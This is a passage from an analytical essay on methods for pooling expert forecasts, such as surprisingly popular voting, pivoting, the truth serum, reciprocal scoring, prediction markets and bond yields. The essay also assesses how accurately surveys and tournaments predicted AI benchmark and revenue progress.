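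They use a simplified model to explain why this works. Suppose that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% would if it weren't. Everyone knows these two figures but not which one applies. Someone who says yes and is 67% confident predicts that 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67% = 86% of people will say yes. Someone who says no and is 83% confident predicts 71% by the same calculation with different weights. Every prediction lies between 67% and 95%, so if the true share is 67%, it must be lower than the average prediction.

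The table compares this with a similar model for Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different meta-predictions, so any formula that uses only votes and confidence levels must get one of the questions wrong.

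Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where they had also asked about confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. On trivia, people mostly predicted that others would split nearly evenly, so their predictions gave the method little information.

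The artworks are the closest of these to forecasting. Everyone knows that expensive pieces are rare, so people hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. For a piece worth $100,000, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted their shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by in effect requiring only about 25% of the votes to call a piece expensive. Forecasters who all start by assuming that AI will progress at its usual pace may have the same problem.

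The method could also use secret information without anyone having to describe it. Suppose 100 researchers say whether some system will solve a benchmark within a year. Thirty have seen unreleased results and say yes, and they predict that 40% of the group will agree. The other 70 say no and predict that 10% will say yes. The average prediction is 19% but the actual share is 30%, so "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer.

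But people with a strange belief often know that it is unusual too. Suppose 10 people out of 100 think that the moon landings were fake and predict that 5% of the group will agree with them, while the other 90 predict 2%. The average prediction is 2.3%, which is below the actual 10%, so the surprisingly popular answer is that the landings were fake. The proof rules this out by assuming that everyone agrees about what each piece of evidence would mean and how common it would be, but AI researchers don't agree about this. People who expect HLMI in three years and people who think it will never arrive both know that their views are unusual, and the method can't be used to identify which of them, if either, is well informed.

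Most of the original tests were about facts that some participants already knew. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tried the method on future events: football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. When they applied it to people who had shown expertise on a test, it did only slightly better than other ways of combining predictions. Few people know the result of a game in advance, so there may be little hidden knowledge to find.

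Ranking several outcomes is harder still. AI systems could solve five benchmarks in 120 possible orders, too many for anyone to sensibly predict how many colleagues will choose each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore develops a version of the method that combines votes and predictions about parts of the ranking.

### Minimal pivoting

For a quantity or a probability, the analyst can use meta-predictions to correct the average forecast. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask each person for her own estimate and for her guess of the others' average. The simplest version of their method, minimal pivoting, is

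pooled forecast = 2 × mean answer − mean meta-prediction.

If the mean forecast is 30% and the mean meta-prediction is 20%, the pooled forecast is 2 × 30 − 20 = 40%.

Suppose many researchers estimate what percentage of a benchmark's problems a new system will solve. They have all read the same report, which suggests 10%. Each has also tried the system on a few problems, and these private trials average 50%, which is the true figure. If each researcher weights the report and her own trial equally, the mean forecast is 30%. The report has half the weight in that average, although it is only one piece of evidence and the group has many private trials.

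A researcher knows that everyone else has read the report, but she can only guess what their trials showed. Her best guess is her own forecast. If she forecasts 30%, she predicts that the others will average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20%. This meta-prediction is 10 points closer to the report's figure than her forecast is. Moving the pool 10 points the other way, from 30% to 40%, corrects part of the error. The full correction would be 30 + 10/0.5 = 50%, but this requires knowing that the researchers gave half their weight to private evidence. Minimal pivoting uses the smallest correction consistent with the model, so in the ideal case it moves the pool in the right direction without overshooting.

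*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a stronger correction, which would help in this example but is more likely to overcorrect. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) instead uses people's predictions of each other's estimates to set the pool weights.

The main assumptions in Peker's *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* are that people start from a common view, that their private evidence is independent and unbiased, and that they combine it sensibly and understand how others combine theirs. If the researchers' private trials all used problems that had leaked into the training data, their average would be too high, and pivoting would push the forecast further in the wrong direction.

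In Palley and Soll's experiments, people estimated how often a biased coin would land heads. Pivoting tended to help most when the true chance was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%, which is a drawback for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The formula can also give a negative probability, such as −2% when the mean forecast is 5% and the mean meta-prediction is 12%.

Correcting for shared evidence doesn't solve everything either. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* argues that the average performs poorly partly because it double-counts shared evidence, but also because it can give private evidence too little weight. The two researchers who both said 75% had independent evidence, so their average counted nothing twice, but it was still 75% when the right answer was 90%.

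### Rewarding honesty without an outcome

So far the analyst has had to trust people to give honest answers. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, gives them a reason to, even if nobody will ever learn the truth. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how the group's answers will be distributed. Her score is

ln(actual share of her answer / predicted share of her answer)
+ the sum, over all answers, of x × ln(y / x),

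where x is an answer's actual share and y is the share she predicted. The first part rewards her for an answer that is more common than the group predicted (using the geometric mean of the predictions). The second rewards accurate predictions and is highest, at zero, when she predicts every share exactly.

In the Philadelphia model, the first part gives ln(33/18) = 0.62 to people who say no and ln(67/81) = −0.19 to people who say yes. Someone who believes yes doesn't know this in advance. Averaging over the possibilities that she is right and that she is wrong, she expects 0.01 from saying yes and −0.55 from saying no. Someone who believes no expects −0.14 from saying yes and 0.32 from saying no. So both do best by telling the truth, as long as they think others will too. This works because a person's own opinion is some evidence of how common it is, so she should expect the group to underestimate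 it.

In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum in a survey of about 2,000 psychologists on questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Few people would falsely confess to fraud, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports that another experiment found the method also makes online surveys more honest. But most participants can't be expected to work out the formula, and part of the effect may come from telling them that honesty is rewarded.

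Karger and colleagues propose a simpler method, called reciprocal scoring. The analyst recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into separate teams, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and be accurate, each person's best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

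Their first study tested this on ten questions that had answers a few weeks later, about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In one, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the true values won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the winners were random. The table shows the typical error relative to the third group's average, with lower numbers being better:

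| | Best single estimate | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring for single estimates and slightly worse for full ranges. However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes, so the people trying to match them were predicting forecasts made with an incentive to be accurate. On a question about HLMI, both teams would be trying only to match each other.

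The second study was closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Some later research supports parts of the rankings, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But the two teams combined rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

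The forecasters did worse on the total number of deaths. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual number had already reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Two skilled teams can therefore agree closely on which policies are better and still badly underestimate the problem.

### Does this reward conformity?

Karger and colleagues discuss the most obvious risk themselves. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, do a quick internet search and say 100 million, or do no work and say zero. Once they have all settled on one of these answers, none of them gains by changing hers alone.

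If everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the research, the others have to do it too. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing people who care about their reputation for careful work, and having outside judges score their explanations. They also recommend anonymous teams, so that friends can't coordinate. After the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports sometimes differed from their beliefs, though usually by a small margin.

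A harder case is someone who has done the research and thinks the other team is wrong. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate for HLMI is 2030, but she expects the other team's median to be 2045. If she cares only about the prize, she should say 2045. If she also cares about the truth, but a third as much, her best answer is

(1 × 2030 + 3 × 2045) / 4 = 2041.

Karger and colleagues' model avoids this because it assumes that her own evidence is also her best guide to what the others think, so she has no reason to expect their median to differ from her estimate. They suggest large teams for cases where she has found something unusual. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it as well, there is only a 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% chance that nobody does. This argument works well for an obscure article, but not for an unreleased result that only one company's employees have seen. Even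 with the article, one person finding it is not enough to move the other team's median unless that person shares it with the team.

The truth serum is better for this forecaster, since it can reward a minority answer. But if everyone in the group holds the same mistaken belief and knows that the others do too, they all give the wrong answer, predict that everyone will agree, and score zero, so their answers don't reveal the mistake. Prelec and colleagues accept that the method can only find the best answer given the available evidence, and suggest wording questions to reflect this, as in "Given current evidence, is it more likely or not…?" I think this is a fair reply for a policymaker who has to decide now. It is less reassuring about AI, where forecasters have tended to underestimate progress year after year, presumably without noticing that they shared the same mistake.

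A partial solution is to include questions that will soon be answered and pay forecasters for accuracy on them. A team that systematically underestimates AI progress would lose money on these questions and might also revise its long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute combined the two kinds of scoring in its 2022 tournament. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want forecasters to predict each other's views on which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce risks. They argue that even modest improvements limited to the next one to five years would be very valuable.

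### Letting money set the weights

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People usually read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance that the event will happen. Traders with more confidence or more money have more influence on the price, and none of them has to explain their judgement.

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for trusting prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and that the people who have it can't easily pass it on to a central planner. In his example, when somebody finds a new use for tin or a tin mine closes, the price rises and people all over the world use less of it. Almost none of them need to know what happened. Hayek was writing about how an economy allocates goods, but the same argument applies to forecasts. A researcher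 who has a vague sense that models are about to improve can buy a contract, and her tacit judgement affects the price.

The weights in this pool have a simple form if traders have logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% gain matters equally to rich and poor traders. A trader with wealth w who believes the probability is p then buys

w × (p − price) / (price × (1 − price))

contracts, where a negative number means that she sells. Every purchase needs a seller, so these must add up to zero, and that happens when

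price = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

As Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed in 2006, the price is therefore the wealth-weighted mean of the traders' beliefs, which is a linear pool.

Suppose Ana has $300 and believes that a system will solve a benchmark within a year with 80% probability, while Bea has $100 and believes 40%. The price is (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 70 cents, and Ana buys about 143 contracts from Bea. The outcome then changes their wealth:

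| | Ana's wealth | Bea's wealth | Ana's weight in the next market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $300 | $100 | 75% |
| If a system solves it | $343 | $57 | 86% |
| If none does | $200 | $200 | 50% |

The market multiplies each trader's wealth by the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability the price implied. It therefore reweights people by past accuracy without an analyst having to score them. But Ana may have started with more money because she inherited it or owns shares in an AI company, and it can take many markets for her wealth to reflect how well she forecasts. The formula also leaves out that real traders learn from the price.

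Weighted and extremized team forecasts beat the market in an experiment within the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to give probabilities in polls and receive Brier scores, on 261 events over two years. The polls' advantage over the market was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time. This matters for AI because people most want forecasts of distant events.

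### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

Prediction markets are tiny compared with bond markets, where investors have trillions of dollars at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in early 2023 that long-term interest rates already contain a forecast of transformative AI. If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. The usual formula is

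r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, g is the growth rate and σ is how strongly they want to even out their spending over time. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the usual definition of explosive growth, gives 31%.

The US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake, and they considered the first a reasonable default. They described asset prices as very roughly a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of their argument, adds evidence from 89 countries that real interest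 rates tend to be higher when people expect more growth.

A low interest rate is stronger evidence against a near-certainty of explosive growth than against a modest chance of it. Suppose growth over the next 20 years will be either 2% or 30% a year. With the same values of ρ and σ, the 20-year real rate should be:

| Chance of 30% growth | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
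| 100% | 31.3% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is worth most to investors if they stay relatively poor. Many other things, such as an ageing population, can move the rate by half a percentage point, so an analyst couldn't tell a 10% chance from none.

Economists have also questioned whether the effect goes in the direction Chow and colleagues claim. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mostly brought new products, for example, people might want to save to buy them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which automating most human labor raises growth from 2% to 11% but lowers the risk-free rate to near zero. In models like this, most of the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Everyone else expects to do less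 well and wants safe savings, which pushes interest rates down. An analyst who used Chow and colleagues' theory to interpret a falling interest rate would conclude that investors had become more sceptical about AI, when they might have become more convinced.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The falls exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner. On the simple theory, this means the typical release made investors expect slightly less growth or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi list several other explanations, including that AI makes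 rich people richer and they save more, or that it improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) extended an earlier version of their study to open models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models but rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. It also made little difference in his data whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their dates earlier or later. He suggests that investors may care about who will profit from a model, but warns that release dates might coincide with other market news and that there are few data.

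So investors probably respond to AI news, but nobody knows what they have concluded from it. Technology companies' spending on AI gives a different impression. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who use a model to infer expectations of high growth from that spending. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates. An analyst running a survey could at least ask the respondents what they meant.

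### Prediction markets on AI itself

A contract on a specific AI event is much easier to interpret than a bond yield. Björkegren mentions an active market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. Its price began to rise on August 3, 2025, four days before the release. The traders may have had inside information or noticed hints from the company. Either way, the price reflected some information before the official announcement, and nobody had to give reasons.

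But a release date is an unusually favourable case, because the company's employees know roughly when the release will come and the market pays out within days. The example doesn't show that traders can predict what a model will be able to do a year later. A market also needs enough traders. Boston University's *The wisdom of the crowd and prediction markets* describes a study of sports betting in which adjusted prices gave significantly more accurate predictions when many people took part. Markets on technical AI questions often have few participants, so one person with a strong opinion can move the price a long way.

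Employees who know about an unreleased result also risk their jobs, and possibly prosecution, if they trade on it. This weakens Hayek's argument where it would be most useful, because markets work best when people with private knowledge are willing to bet.

Long-range questions are harder still, because a bet ties up the trader's money. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if HLMI exists by then, and the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A certain dollar in 24 years is worth only 31 cents to her today. If she thinks HLMI by 2050 is 60% likely, the contract is worth about 19 cents to her, so she has no reason to buy it at 20. Reading that price as a 20% chance would be a large mistake. The market could fix this by paying interest on stakes, but little wealth would move from bad forecasters to good ones until 2050.

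## How accurate have pooled forecasts of AI progress been?

Most pooled forecasts of AI capabilities have underestimated progress, a few by decades. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and economic growth have been more accurate so far, because they mostly predicted little change and little has happened. Pooling cancels errors in opposite directions, but most of the errors about capabilities were underestimates.

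### Early surveys and contests

AI Impacts' first survey looked very accurate for several years. In 2016 the researchers it surveyed gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded their forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Their dates were too late for six milestones and too early for six, and only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range.

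But Alexander could grade only the milestones that AI had already reached or that were overdue. The same researchers didn't expect AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal until 2066. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't get a paper into such a journal that year. By August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she had decided that her prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. If her prediction did fail, the researchers' 2016 forecast was 40 years too late.

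The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and its forecasts were much less accurate. By 2023 AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the median date and none later, and eight of the nine came before the researchers' 90% ranges began. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. They gave 2027 as the date when AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, though a program had already beaten champions in 2019.

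Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, rather than a date. The two surveys were six years apart, and the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later between them. If someone always says that a moderately hard task is six years away, their 2016 forecast would have looked very accurate for a task that AI learned in 2022, but the same answer in 2022 would have looked very inaccurate.

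Professional forecasters also underestimated progress in a contest organized by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. In August 2021, they predicted that by June 2022 the best system would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The MATH score was about what they had expected for 2025. But they overestimated progress on making image classifiers resist tampering. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress in a Metaculus tournament, where cash prizes gave them a reason to be careful.

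### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts supplied inputs to the Direct Approach, allows a closer comparison between groups. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and experts worked on its questions over four months in 2022. Prizes rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first answered alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's reasoning before giving their final answers.

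By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI achieved. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts, and the last question was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025:

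| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 10% chance do happen, so any one of these misses is forgivable. How bad they are together depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If any AI that could win Olympiad gold would also do this well on the other three, the chance would be 1 in 43. For the experts, the figures are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. AI abilities tend to rise together, so the true chances are probably closer to 1 in 43 and 1 in 12, but even 1 in 43 is embarrassing for the superforecasters.

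Yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Many of the non-AI questions concerned things that changed slowly or not at all. Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, were at least as accurate as individual forecasters. Expecting little change probably helped the superforecasters on those questions and hurt them on AI.

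Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So their low AI forecasts didn't come from general pessimism about technology.

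Pooling forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one who beats 84% of the others. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the pooled forecasts were more accurate than a rule that assumed no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than one that extended the trend.

Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, including those from AI, so weighting forecasters by past accuracy wouldn't have moved the pooled risk estimates much. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. If people who are better at forecasting AI do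 tend to hold a particular view of AI risk, that pattern could easily be missing from these scores.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts recruited, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members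 of the public.

On most questions about quantities, panelists give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles, and explain their reasoning. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. But the computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar answers when compared as groups, so adding another profession to the panel would probably not have changed the medians much.

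The panel's misstated scenario question doesn't affect the forecasts below, which are about measurable quantities. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supplies the FrontierMath result and the revenue figures:

| Question | Group | Median forecast | Result so far |
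|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts | 75% by 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| | Public | 50% by 2030 | |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | at least 33%, soon after the December 2025 survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| | Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | |
| | Public | 3 hours | |
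| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026 |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed 90% more than three years early. The superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts across the panel's first three surveys.

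Sources disagree about the result on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives 33%, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored on problems from the third quarter of 2025. That set had 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025, without naming the set. This could be a better result on another set of the same size, since eight out of 15 is 53%. It could also be a score on medium problems, since PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that 53% was the best score on those when the benchmark came out, and that no model had then solved any of the hard ones. Until someone matches Todd's figure to a set of hard problems, 33% is the safer number to use.

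The 33% score is imprecise because it is based on only 15 problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best score by any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that earlier models had between them solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one. The experts' forecast was too low, but perhaps by less than the gap between 14% and 33%.

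Some panelists were much closer than the median forecast. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

Mathematics has produced an even bigger surprise. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians may need several years to validate it, so it is too early to score these forecasts.

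### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expect rapid progress have done better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers for forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 people who answered as mostly junior, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts were:

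| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

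The pooled forecasts were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too low on two, and too high on one. They also overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because people who worry about AI expect others to start worrying soon.

The forecasters did less well at predicting OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise during 2025, a 30% chance for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a 65% chance for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge their skill.

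Even though progress was fast that year, the people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for it than those who expected HLMI later. So accuracy over one year didn't identify who was right about the long run in this group either.

The AI Futures Project has graded the predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. By its estimate, progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year's worth of predicted progress took about 18 months. An update from mid-2026, which Todd cites, puts the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario described what its authors thought was the most likely path, but their median dates were later, so progress slightly slower than the scenario's doesn't mean that their overall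 forecasts were too fast.

Whether the pace is 65% or 90% depends on which measurements one trusts. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's grading points to METR's finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. When maintainers judge the fixes, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on those tasks falls from about 50 minutes to about eight. Forecasters could therefore claim to be right whether they had predicted test scores or useful software.

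### Were company leaders the most accurate?

Todd compared the main groups of forecasters in October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months. In his view, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is to expect something in six to 18 months when a leader says it will happen in six.

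The ranking of superforecasters fits the 2022 tournament well. It fits the recent LEAP surveys less well, because the public expected slower progress than superforecasters did on FrontierMath and METR's time horizon. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had, so they may notice change fairly quickly even if they are slow to expect it.

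Todd's questions could also make forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. He relies mainly on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and revenue, all of which go up when models improve, so he may be counting one mistake several times. Timing adds to the problem because the record score on a fixed test can't fall. By October 2026, a forecast for December could have been proved too low but not yet too high.

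*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a much earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The scenario's technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political and cultural predictions didn't.

Todd does credit most forecasters with expecting no large effects on GDP or employment by now. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, from the newsletter Klement on Investing, summarizes a 2026 survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over five years. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4%. Those forecasts run to 2030, so they haven't been properly tested yet.

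Company leaders' forecasts about jobs were less accurate. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by spring 2026 than it did. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had said half of all white-collar jobs were at risk, and now describes automation as making workers more productive.

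The choice of leaders and claims matters even more than the choice of questions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger says it picks the loudest predictions, which are presumably also some of the boldest. It also treats a prediction that comes true two months late the same as one that is 20 years off, whereas Todd's rule allows a year's delay. Given these differences in selection and scoring, the Ledger's verdict and Todd's can both be correct.

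Todd's rule is so loose that a forecast can hardly fail it. In January 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026), Amodei said that AI might be six to 12 months from doing everything that software engineers do. Stretched as Todd suggests, that forecast would count as correct if it came true at any time from July 2026 to January 2029. Amodei also said only "might" and gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. The LEAP panelists faced a much harder test, because they gave numbers on questions they didn't choose. The leaders' most important prediction, human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, is still open.

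Leaders seem to have been more accurate than superforecasters about what AI can do and less accurate about its effect on jobs. That is some reason to take their technical claims seriously, but it isn't enough to set their weight in a pool, which would require forecasts from both groups on the same questions.

### Why were the forecasts too low?

One cause was that AI started to improve faster in 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

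The time-horizon forecasts show how much the choice of trend matters. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months, as horizons had on average from 2019 to 2025, it would reach

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

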